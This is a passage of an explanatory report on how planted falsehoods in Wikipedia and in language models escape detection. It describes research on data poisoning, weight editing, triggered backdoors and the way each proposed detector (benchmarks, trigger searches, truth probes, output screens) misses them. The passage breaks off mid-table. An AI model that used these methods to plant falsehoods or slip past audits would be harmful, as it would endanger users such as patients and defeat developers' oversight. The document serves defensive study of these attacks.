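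In several of these cases, people first noticed something odd near the false claim rather than the claim itself. The dictionary editor saw a gap in the entry. In BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, the 15-year-old who started the toaster investigation says he doubted only the photograph, which the hoaxer had made from a picture of himself, and did not suspect that the inventor was imaginary. When he posted his doubts on Reddit, other pupils replied that they had used the picture in school presentations. The article had been accepted for ten years, but Wikipedia's editors heard about the discussion and nominated it for deletion less than a day after his post.

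An assistant's answer contains fewer such clues. It seldom includes a doctored photograph, and a reader who asks about two drugs doesn't expect an etymology.

Other falsehoods came to light because someone who knew the truth happened to see them. Joe Streater had played basketball for Boston College but left before the season in which players took money to shave points. In August 2008 an anonymous user added his name to the Wikipedia article on the scandal five times, in an edit that made the page only 43 characters longer. A reviewer for the sports-media website Awful Announcing wondered why a documentary about the scandal didn't mention Streater, and one of the players involved wrote in to explain that he hadn't been on the team. Of these cases, this is the closest to factual corruption, because the article was largely true apart from one false detail and it took a player with first-hand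 knowledge to correct it.

Some false claims are exposed only when the person who planted them confesses. infoDOCKET's *The Signpost Asks, “How Many More Hoaxes Will Wikipedia Find?”* (2014) quotes an account of a false claim that the journalist EJ Dickson and a friend added to Wikipedia as students. It stayed there for more than five years, and many people read it without suspicion, until Dickson saw others repeating it on Twitter and confessed. An attacker who meant to do harm would be unlikely to confess.

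### When a falsehood becomes its own evidence

In July 2008 a 17-year-old American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up and gave no source. Newspapers, websites and a book from a university press picked it up from Wikipedia. The Wikipedia article then cited one of those newspapers as a source for the name.

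Researchers call this circular reporting, in which a claim seems to have several independent sources but all of them go back to one. By the time the joke was revealed in 2014, it was hard even to call the name false. MercatorNet's *How Wikipedia can turn fiction into fact* notes that some people, at least on the internet, really did call coatis Brazilian aardvarks by then.

The toaster hoaxer used the same process on purpose. He added increasingly ridiculous details to the MacMasters article, waited for the press to repeat them, and cited the press coverage. More than a dozen books eventually named MacMasters as the inventor of the electric toaster. The Scottish government's promotional website listed the toaster among the nation's inventions, and a primary school held a day of activities in MacMasters's memory.

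In the Streater case, circular reporting made the error harder to correct. People had occasionally remarked on message boards that he wasn't on the team that year, but others dismissed them because the Associated Press and Sports Illustrated had both named him. The journalist who settled the matter also hesitated at first, because there were "too many references all over the web" to a claim that turned out to have no support before August 2008.

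At least some falsehoods get harder to detect with age, apart from any effect of the easy ones being caught first. A careful reader who doubts a new falsehood can look it up and find no support for it, but a few years later the same reader may find a newspaper and two books that have copied it. Copying can also help expose a falsehood by bringing it to someone who knows better, as happened with Dickson.

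An assistant could start the same process. If students and bloggers copied its answer about simvastatin onto their own pages, a user who searched the web to check it might find it confirmed. A second assistant that searched the web might repeat the answer, and its agreement would look like independent support.

Copies of a hoax can also outlast the original. Mustelodon had spread to the Catalan, Spanish, Dutch and Serbian Wikipedias, and Enwebb describes using machine translation to find the right place to report it on these unfamiliar sites. The Serbian article had carried a note warning that all its information came from the English version and that the animal's existence was doubtful, but this doubt had not reached English Wikipedia. TheJournal.ie reports that Jar'Edo Wens also remained in several other languages after the English article was removed, and that he had already appeared in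 a book about atheism.

### Searching by machine

Some researchers have used software to look for old errors instead of waiting for a reader who knows enough to notice them, which is slow. Kumar and colleagues trained a program to recognise hoaxes from an article's length, layout and links, earlier mentions of its subject elsewhere in Wikipedia, and the record of the person who created it. The program correctly classified 92% of a test set containing equal numbers of successful hoaxes and genuine articles.

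The researchers then ran their hoax detector on Wikipedia. It flagged an article on Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, that had been up for six years and 11 months, and one on Maurice Foxell, supposedly a children's author and knight, that had been up for a year and seven months. Editors confirmed both as hoaxes and deleted them.

Even with a 92% success rate, the program would flag mostly genuine articles if hoaxes were rare. Suppose one article in 1,000 is a hoax and the program is right 92% of the time about hoaxes and genuine articles alike. Among 100,000 articles, it would flag 92 of the 100 hoaxes and about 8,000 genuine articles, so an editor would have to check nearly 90 flagged articles to find one hoax. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging an article would reduce the false alarms but miss more hoaxes. Anyone who searched an AI assistant for a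 few planted falsehoods among millions of true statements would have the same problem.

The program also depended on evidence from outside the text, such as a new account with no earlier edits, or a subject that nobody had mentioned until an hour before the article appeared. Kumar and colleagues tested it on pairs of one hoax and one genuine article, choosing the two groups to be similar in length and layout. It identified the hoax in 86% of pairs, well ahead of human readers. When it could use only the articles' appearance, it got 47%, no better than chance. A language model's weights don't record who supplied a fact or when it first appeared. A developer could look for such clues in the training data, but would first have to know which documents to examine.

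RetractionBot compares the papers cited in Wikipedia articles with the public database of retractions and marks any match in the reference list. Shi and colleagues found that editors corrected citations at 2.34 times the rate once the bot had flagged them, after adjusting for other differences between the papers and pages. This was the strongest association they measured, although the citations the bot flagged may have differed from the others in ways they didn't record. Editors still had to decide what to do with each sentence that cited a retracted paper, and some flagged citations stayed in place.

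The bot doesn't have to judge what is true because someone else has already compiled the list of errors. No such list exists for planted falsehoods, but a developer could test the assistant with direct questions drawn from a trusted list of facts, such as the interactions on official drug labels. These tests could catch the simvastatin answer on the first day.

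## Laboratory experiments with poisoned language models

Many tests of language models are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions that produce a single average score. Few were designed to detect planted falsehoods. Several research teams have deliberately poisoned models and then tested them on such benchmarks.

### Harmful answers and normal scores

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced a small part of the Pile with false medical text written by an AI. The Pile is one of the most popular public collections of training text, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system behind the study. Replacing 0.001% of the data, roughly one word in 100,000, raised the rate of harmful answers by 4.8% but did not change scores on standard benchmarks, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin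 and colleagues, 2025). *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the clinical review of the answers as blinded, meaning the reviewers did not know which model had written each answer.

Doctors who used such a model would struggle to notice a rise of this size. If the share of harmful answers rose from 10% to 14.8%, for example, a reviewer would have to grade more than 700 answers from the poisoned model, and as many from a clean one, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A doctor in practice has no clean copy for comparison. The researchers also used prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, so everyday questions might have revealed even less. The benchmarks alone did not reveal the poisoning, though the researchers later built a screen for false medical answers.

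In the earlier paper *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) edited medical facts directly in a model's weights instead of changing its training data. They changed one layer, about 1.1% of the weights, and tested the method on 1,025 false statements. After one edit, a model described nitroprusside, a drug for lowering blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. It repeated this claim in different contexts, and across the whole set the false answers persisted when the researchers rephrased the questions. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, did not change.

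Han and colleagues also wrote a false statement for each of 1,048 questions from the American medical licensing exam and edited these statements into a newer model. The model's answers changed on only 36% of the questions. Either many of the edits failed or the model could answer many questions without the altered fact. In both cases, questions on exactly the right subjects did not reveal most of the tampering.

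*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They used sound medical answers for one version and answers that recommended dangerous drug combinations for another. The last three columns of the table give scores on medical benchmarks.

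| Answers used in training | Recommended a dangerous combination | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5% | 80.8% | 73.1% | 67.7% |
| Poisoned | 60.2% | 80.2% | 71.7% | 61.2% |

Yang and colleagues call the scores similar, but on PubMedQA the gap of 6.5 points is about three times its standard error. Still, a third version, which they trained on sound answers about diagnostic tests, scored 61.6% on PubMedQA, so a developer who saw only the poisoned model's 61.2% would have no reason to be suspicious. The poisoned model was hardly subtle in use, though. It recommended a dangerous combination in six cases out of ten, and a pharmacist who used it for an afternoon would know that something was wrong.

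### Why an average hides one false fact

Tian and Rizoiu, of the University of Technology Sydney, planted a much narrower error. They trained a model with nine billion weights on documents that put the spleen on the right side of the body instead of the left. They then trained a second copy of the original model on matched documents that put the spleen in the correct place.

This truthful twin is needed because further training of any kind can damage a model, and that damage can look like a sign of tampering. On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the poisoned model's score fell from 77.35% to 69.35%, and the truthful twin's fell to 69.56%. Nearly all of the drop came from the extra training, since the twins differed by only 0.21 percentage points, or 30 questions.

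The 30-question difference could easily be due to chance. Exactly one of the twins was right on 434 questions, the truthful model on 232 and the poisoned model on 202. If the falsehood had no effect on the benchmark, each of those questions would be equally likely to favor either model. The difference between the two counts would then have a standard deviation of √434, or about 21, and would have to reach about 41 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

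A single falsehood can't produce a difference that large, because MMLU has only six questions that mention the spleen. If the poisoned model had missed all six and all else had stayed equal, its score would have dropped by 6/14,042, or 0.04 percentage points. In general, a falsehood that spoils k answers out of N lowers the score by k/N. The drop is detectable only if k is more than about twice √D, where D is the number of questions on which the two versions disagree.

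The poisoned model answered all six questions correctly, including two that ask where the spleen is. But when Tian and Rizoiu asked 12 questions of their own about the spleen's position, the model preferred the false answer every time. So a benchmark can miss a planted falsehood even when it includes a relevant question, perhaps because its multiple-choice wording differs from the text the model learned the falsehood from.

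A second pair of models, one taught that the capital of Spain is Madrid and the other that it is Beijing, gave a similar result, with a difference of 0.31 points. When Tian and Rizoiu repeated that training with a different random starting point, the truthful model scored 10.4 points below the poisoned one, so chance differences between training runs can be far larger than the effect of a falsehood. When each question came with five worked examples, the poisoned model scored 1.16 points below its truthful twin, a statistically clear difference. But it scored almost exactly the same as the original model (72.08% against 72.07%). A developer normally has an earlier version to compare with but no truthful twin, so would have seen no change.

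### Facts that pass a direct question

Testing a model with direct questions avoids the problem with averages, provided that the developer asks about the right fact. Most earlier studies judged poisoning this way, though Slocum and colleagues (2025) also tested implanted claims in later tasks. Tian and Rizoiu invented a game called Guess the Capital to test how well a model's direct answer about a fact predicts what happens when something else depends on that fact.

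They first trained eight models, ranging from half a billion to 48 billion weights, on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They used 1,000 false sentences for each country whose facts they altered. They also trained matching models on the same number of true sentences in the same positions. None of the training text mentioned the game.

In the game, a simple computer program has to pick a country's capital from eight cards showing the true capital, the false one and six other cities. The program has no geographic data of its own, so it relies on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities. It then picks the card that best fits the answers.

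Any two cards differ on exactly four of the seven questions, so a single wrong answer can't change the result. For Berlin to beat Paris, the model's answers have to match Berlin's card on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two if a tie-break also favors Berlin. The program always follows the same rule, so the twins can get different results only if they answer differently. The table shows half of the models.

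| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | False picks, truthful twin | False picks, poisoned | Correct picks, truthful twin | Correct picks, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

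All eight models almost always preferred the false capital when asked directly, but poisoning raised the share of false picks in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game tolerates single errors, which explains only part of this gap. On a single question that separated the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model answered in favor of the false capital 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for truthful models.

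A falsehood can therefore be obvious in a direct answer but rarely surface in work that depends on it. People who use an assistant mainly for such work would have fewer chances to notice. The errors they did see might also mislead them about the cause. Gemma-2-9B lost 26.4 points of accuracy, but its picks of the false city rose by only 10.3 points, and in the rest of its new errors it picked other cities. A mixture of answers, some fitting Paris and some fitting Berlin, can match a third city's card best, and someone investigating that error would have no reason to search for Berlin.

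Corruption is harder to detect when a model answers a direct question correctly but still picks the false answer in a game. When Tian and Rizoiu halved the dose to 500 false sentences, the two smallest models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, so those facts would have passed a direct question test. Yet these facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which a correct pick changed to the false capital in the smaller model, and 12 of 18 in the larger. By comparison, two truthful models that differed only in their random starting point produced about three such changes at the smaller size and one or two at the larger.

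A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close these facts came to failing. Tian and Rizoiu measured the smaller model's preference for the true capital on a logarithmic scale where zero is a tie. For the facts that passed, the false sentences had cut that preference from 18.4 to 0.15. The result comes from two very small models and a few dozen facts, so it shows that a model can pass even when its preference for the true answer has been greatly weakened, but it gives little idea of how often this happens.

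The wording of the question also affected how often the models gave false answers. After 128 repetitions of each falsehood, Llama-3.1-8B gave the false capital for six of 12 countries when the researchers asked for the city, and for 11 when they asked for a sentence. A small Qwen model gave 11 false capitals when asked for the city, but the true capital in all 12 sentences. For ten of Llama's 17 false answers, the model gave the true capital a higher probability than the false one when the researchers compared the two names, so a test based on that comparison would have missed all ten errors.

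Another of the poisoned models correctly gave Chile's currency as the Chilean peso when the prompt asked for the answer alone. When the prompt asked it to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then gave the currency as the euro. Across 231 questions of this kind, asking for the capital first produced the false city's currency or continent 63 times, and asking for the answer alone did so once. Only four of the prompts met every condition the researchers had set for a clean comparison, so the frequency is uncertain. A corrupted medical assistant could behave the same way. A tester who asked for a one-word answer about simvastatin might get the right one, while a student who asked for an explanation might get the dangerous claim.

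### A story that outlasts its number

Besides the artificial false capitals, Tian and Rizoiu used a real piece of misinformation from Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Posts on Facebook claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people for various bushfire-related offences. Some received only a caution, and 24 were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose.

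The researchers mixed 100 passages from these posts into other training text, making up 1.76% of the total, and trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on it. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. Each model then wrote answers to 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, ten of which didn't mention arson. They repeated the training three times with each kind of text, which gave 36 answers for each.

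Models given the false posts produced the claim that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with three of 36 after the corrected posts and one of 36 after neutral text. Across runs with the false posts, the count ranged from two to eight of 12 answers. The claim was most common in briefings, appearing in seven of nine.

Only seven of the 15 false answers included the number 183. Others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests. An auditor who knew about the Facebook posts and searched the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false ones. Checking whether the count was right would have worked no better, because models of this size made ordinary errors often enough to hide the planted one. They gave a wrong number of people charged in 17 of 36 answers after the false posts and in 18 of 36 after the corrected ones.

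To separate the number from the story, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that combined each count with each description.

| Count in the training text | Description in the training text | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 0% | 41.7% |
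| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but the pattern is clear. The models learned the count and the accusation separately, so a model can attach a false accusation to a correct number and still pass a test about numbers.

As training on the posts continued, the models also gave the exact figure of 183 less often, in three of 48 answers, down from 22. Wrong decisions nevertheless rose over the same period from 78 in 96 to 86 in 96, because the two decision rules depended on whether the count was above 50 or above 100, and most models still gave large numbers. The posts don't account for all of these errors, since models that had read only neutral text made 68 wrong decisions out of 96 by the end. No model in any group ever settled on the correct figure of 24.

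In one test, the prompt itself explained the difference between the legal categories, and none of 12 answers from the poisoned models mentioned arson arrests. An assistant that looks up a reliable page before answering would have the same advantage.

### Repairing the answer

A developer who finds a falsehood might train the model further on the correct fact, ask the question again, and record the problem as solved. Tian and Rizoiu tried this on a model with 1.5 billion weights that had been trained on false capitals. After the correction, it chose the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons, but it picked the right card in the game only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among eight. Matching models trained on the true capitals scored 88.4% after the same correction.

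Before the correction, the poisoned model had played well, with between 81% and 94% of its picks right. Afterwards, its yes-or-no answers were close to random, though it chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. The correction had restored the fact but broken the model's ability to use it, at least in this form. If something similar happened to an assistant, users would start to see errors that looked nothing like the original falsehood, after the developer thought the problem was fixed.

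That damage may be unusual, since it comes from three training runs of one small model, in the less realistic of two versions of the experiment. In the more realistic version, the false sentences stood alongside true ones, as they would if an attacker added pages to the web without removing anyone else's. After correction, the poisoned models in that version scored 82.7% in the game, down from 88.8%, and some did better than their twins while others did worse. In other model families, even the truthful twins lost the ability to make decisions, so the researchers could not attribute the loss to poisoning.

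### How much planted text a model would read

The capital experiments used a very high proportion of false sentences, between 21% and 35% of the training text for the smallest models. Nobody could corrupt that much of a data set collected from the whole web, so the results show what a corrupted model might look like but not how easily an outsider could produce one.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Graf and colleagues, estimates how much planted text would get through the steps that developers use to prepare training data. The researchers took pages that a public crawler had already saved, replaced the readers' comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through those steps. They posted nothing on real websites.

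Of nearly 182,000 pages, 3.4% had comments. The software that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Filters for rule-breaking formats, language and quality then let 5.5% of the remaining pages through. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data:

3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

That 0.13% is about one in every 750 pages of such a crawl. Wikipedia makes up a smaller share, 0.067%, of one recent training set.

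The filters removed most of the planted comments without detecting that they were planted. Pages with their natural comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. The real inclusion rate could be well below 0.13%, because the study couldn't measure sites' hidden defences against automated comments and used only one public set of filters. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed attacks built on odd strings of text, but about two-thirds of planted claims in plain English survived.

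Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on all of them, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Graf and colleagues estimate that getting 250 pages into the training data would require posting roughly 6,300 public comments.

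The 250 documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Very little in the clean data mentions a rare trigger, so almost nothing there contradicts the poisoned documents. An attacker trying to change a fact such as the capital of France would have to contend with the enormous number of places where the clean data states it correctly.

Tian and Rizoiu varied the number of false sentences, which gives some idea of how much this competition matters. Their two smallest models were also trained on 465 true sentences about each altered country. With 500 false sentences per country, the models preferred the false capital in 54.5% of direct comparisons, and with 1,000 they preferred it in all of them. In a separate run with 999 false sentences shared among all the target countries, neither model wrote a false capital in any of 55 answers,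 though the probability of a false capital rose from under 1% to about 13%.

If large assistants behave in the same way, the number of documents needed to change a fact depends on how often the truth appears in the training data, and 250 is not a safe estimate for every fact. The easiest facts to overwrite would be those that few people write about, which are probably also those that few people can check. The interaction between clarithromycin and simvastatin appears more often than those facts, since it is on drug labels and in pharmacy references, but much less often than the capital of France.

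### Whether later training removes it

Planted text affects the finished assistant only if its effect lasts through post-training. Graf and colleagues trained five models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then gave each ordinary assistant training without planted text. A clean model preferred each company about half the time. The table shows how far the planted text shifted that preference when it made up 0.1% of the training data.

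| Weights in the model | Shift before assistant training | Shift after it | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Assistant training removed more of the effect in the larger models. When the planted text had no labels marking questions and answers, which makes it harder to filter out, the largest model showed no effect after this training. At 0.001%, the same share as in Alber and colleagues' experiment, the planted text still shifted the largest model by 11.2 points before assistant training and 2.3 points after it.

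This trend is the best reason in these experiments to think that many planted falsehoods would never reach the public. Deployed assistants have far more than 1.3 billion parameters, and if the trend continued, post-training would erase most of what an outsider had planted without the developer ever knowing it was there.

But the planted text was opinions about companies. Assistant training gives a model many examples of balanced answers, which could plausibly remove a bias towards Boeing without correcting a false statement about a drug. Souly and colleagues found that larger models were no better protected against a backdoor, which also suggests caution about the trend, although post-training is a different defence from a larger supply of clean text.

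Further training doesn't reliably remove false facts either. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them on more geography, leaving out the altered countries. The false city appeared at the start of 121 of 165 answers before this extra training and 146 afterwards. Training on the correct capitals suppressed the false ones, but only a developer who already knew which facts to correct could do that.

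### Training steps and days

None of these experiments measured how long a falsehood would go undetected. Han and colleagues report that their false facts persisted over time, but they tested this within a single conversation, asking a model about the false fact at the end, after some unrelated questions. Tian and Rizoiu counted 2,048 updates to the weights. A laboratory can complete that many in an afternoon, and they don't correspond to any particular number of days of an assistant's use.

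Chatting with an assistant does not normally alter its weights, so a falsehood stored in them is as strong on day 300 as on day 1 unless the developer retrains or replaces the model. Any change in the detection rate therefore has to come from users, outside investigators or the developer's tests.

The researchers in these studies had planted the falsehoods about spleens and capitals themselves, so they knew exactly what to ask, an advantage a developer would lack.

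## Tests of methods for detecting poisoning and tampering

A developer who doesn't know which fact an attacker has changed can still check the training text, inspect the model and monitor the answers it gives the public. Fendley and colleagues distinguish between how well poisoned text evades detection and how well the model trained on it evades detection. An attacker who plants false web pages has to get past checks on both the text and the model, whereas an insider who edits the weights leaves no text to find.

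### Checking the text before training

Pharmacists would catch the false sentence about simvastatin if they read it before the model learned from it. But *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes expert screening of a whole training set as impractical and prohibitively expensive. The largest training sets contain trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 25,000 working years to read one trillion tokens.

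Developers instead use automatic filters, which work without knowledge of the attack but don't check whether a sentence is true. Graf and colleagues' planted comments passed these filters nearly as often as natural comments did. A filter for truth would need a trusted reference on every subject, and it would have to handle pages that repeat a false claim to correct it, such as a pharmacy newsletter warning readers about the simvastatin myth.

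Developers can also record provenance, meaning where and when they collected each document and how they processed it. Someone who already suspected an odd claim could use this record to find that forty pages making it all appeared in one week. The record doesn't identify false claims by itself, so it has no success rate. Trusting pages by their source can also let false claims through, because a stranger's comment under a newspaper article comes from the newspaper's web address.

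### Searching a finished model for triggers

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 poisoned models to test whether an auditor could find the triggers that change the models' behavior. The models date from July and have between one billion and 70 billion weights. When the trigger appears, some comply with harmful requests, and others label dangerous requests as safe, give gloomy responses, or disparage one famous person. The triggers include the word "pls", a phrase about the year, mentions of Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang.

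The auditor in these tests can examine the model's weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger or whether there is one. The auditor also has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison. Hughes and colleagues chose these rules because an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data, and people who download a model usually never had it.

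Only the crudest search worked. The researchers put each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and counted how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Random guessing would rank it first about once in 24,000 tries.

These results overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers included the trigger among the candidates and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. An auditor without that help could still try every token one at a time, but an exhaustive search would be much harder for longer triggers, since 24,000 tokens form nearly 14 trillion three-token sequences.

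Three more sophisticated searches never found a trigger. They use the model's internal numbers to work out, step by step, which change of wording would do most to produce the bad behaviour. They kept finding generic jailbreaks, wordings that get a model to misbehave whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

Jailbreaks also produced false positives in the crude search. In one model, 97% of random tokens were each enough to make it label dangerous requests as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another, random tokens outperformed the trigger, which ranked 345th. To filter out these false positives, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly a behaviour such as refusal depended on the weights while the model processed a given prompt. A planted trigger bypasses the usual mechanism, so it lowers this measure. Keeping only the candidates that cut it to 80% of its normal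 level or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the real triggers.

The poisoned models' average score on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of clean models' scores. The score on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. It fell in models that had learned to comply with harmful requests and rose in those that had learned to be negative. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a developer could use such a shift as a warning. But they measured the shift against a matching clean model, which the auditor isn't allowed to use under their own rules, and a single false statement about a drug would be unlikely to change the score that much.

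### When the subject is the trigger

One attack in *ToxScreen* needs no special trigger word. The researchers trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up and to behave normally otherwise. In the strongest version at each model size, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative, while prompts about other subjects produced negative remarks about him at most 3% of the time. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack in the collection because an auditor who doesn't already suspect who the target is has nothing to search for. Their crude search did cover this attack, but the program that scored the answers was set up to look for Musk's name.

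The false simvastatin answer resembles this attack but is harder to recognise, because an auditor has to know the truth about the two drugs, whereas hostility to Musk is recognisable without knowing much about him. Someone who knew enough to run a trigger search for this falsehood could ask the model the question directly. Trigger searches are therefore useful mainly against falsehoods that an attacker has made appear only with a particular word or in a particular situation.

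### Challenging what the model says

Another approach is to press the model until it stops asserting the falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well planted facts withstand this pressure. They wanted to build models for safety research, not to catch attackers. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a model with 70 billion weights. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The facts covered four levels of plausibility.

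| Grade | Example | Result of the strictest internal test |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Missed all |
| Event before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Caught all |
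| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Caught all |

The claim that simvastatin and clarithromycin are safe together probably belongs in the third grade.

Challenging the models did little to make them abandon the planted facts. Telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles only slightly reduced the false answers. When a second AI argued against the planted fact for four turns, the models usually kept to it and often argued back with details from the invented documents. The blatant falsehoods were less firmly established. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

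Giving models more time to reason didn't help either. A model with 32 billion parameters had learned that cakes should bake at 450°F. One of its answers mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still recommended 450°F. Across the facts tested, models switched answers partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. A patient who replied "are you sure?" to the simvastatin answer might well get a confident defence of it.

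Slocum and colleagues also labelled each training document as false in a notice at the top. The notices weakened the model's belief in only the blatant falsehoods. So a developer who labelled doubtful pages instead of removing them couldn't rely on the model to discount them.

Falsehoods that an attacker writes directly into the weights may be easier to expose. In the same study, facts planted with a weight-editing method failed to carry over to related questions and did not hold up under pressure. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that a small classifier, trained on a model's outputs and internal activity, can tell edited facts from unedited ones. Someone still has to give the classifier examples of both and the fact to be checked.

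### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes a sentence, it computes a long list of numbers at each layer, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the sentence is true. Slocum and colleagues first trained probes on ordinary general knowledge. Apart from the most blatant cases, these probes mostly classified the planted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A developer using an ordinary truth probe to find planted falsehoods would therefore tend to miss them.

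The results in the table come from a stricter test on a model with eight billion weights. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the model, and also used 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. Without the planted true facts, the probe could have learned to detect anything recent or artificial, rather than falsehood.

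However, the probe had learned from other falsehoods planted by the same method and labelled as false, which a developer would not have. It also partly measured how ordinary a statement seemed, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that it relied on the unusually large number of words expressing surprise in their documents, so it may not have been detecting falsity itself.

When asked whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often named the planted fact. An auditor could ask this question without knowing anything about the attack. But Slocum and colleagues attribute its success to the surprised tone of the training documents, and they warn other researchers to check for such effects before relying on models made this way. The question might not work on a model that learned a false drug fact from a web page written in the flat tone of a leaflet.

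The researchers also told models that someone had recently trained them on false information and asked what it was. This sometimes worked, though much less often after the researchers had mixed ordinary web pages into the training data and taken another step to stop the models from bringing up the planted subject everywhere. Having a second AI question the model over four turns worked better. When the researchers instead said that the recent information was true, the models named the planted fact about as often, because they were raising a subject that training had made prominent rather than identifying an error.

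### False facts in the standing instructions

A false sentence in the system prompt can leave a different clue, because the model may name the prompt as its source. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026), Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in a labelled part of the prompt. When the original eight-billion-weight model gave an answer that agreed with a false fact, it nearly always named the prompt as the source. On simple questions, it used the fact as if it were its own knowledge only 9% of the time.

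The researchers then used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into likely words, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". These appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. The original model rarely wrote the false answers unprompted, so for this test the researchers had it process answers written by another version.

That other version had learned from documents about thousands of different false facts, each document paired with a prompt that stated its fact. With 10,000 facts in training, it treated a new false fact as its own knowledge 86% of the time on simple questions, and the internal signs of falsity largely disappeared. So both clues can help against someone who changes only the prompt, but an attacker who also retrained the model could remove them. The developer could more simply have a person read the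 system prompt, which is short, or have software compare it with the approved version.

### Screening answers as they go out

Alber and colleagues, whose poisoned medical models passed the standard benchmarks, also built a screen for the models' answers that uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical terms and the known relationships between them. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses* (2025) describes a similar screen. A language model picks out the claims in an answer, and software finds each claim's terms in the graph, looks for paths that connect them, and scores the claim by the kind of connection it finds. A developer could use a second AI as the judge instead, but an attacker could poison that one too.

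Alber and colleagues' screen ran in near real time in a simulation, according to NYU Langone. Artsi and colleagues report that it flagged 91.9% of harmful answers (its recall) and that 81.3% of its flags were correct (its precision). However, the combined score they also report is consistent with a precision closer to 80%.

This approach is better suited than most to catching an untriggered falsehood, because it checks whatever the assistant says without users needing to know the attacker's subject. It works only with a good graph, which must record that the two drugs are dangerous together, not just that both are medicines. The precision figure also depends on the share of test answers that were harmful.

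Suppose a medical assistant gives a million answers a day, of which ten contain the planted simvastatin claim and 20,000 contain ordinary errors. The screen flags 92% of false answers and 5% of correct ones.

| Type of answer | Answers per day | Flags per day |
|---|---|---|
| Planted falsehood | 10 | 9 |
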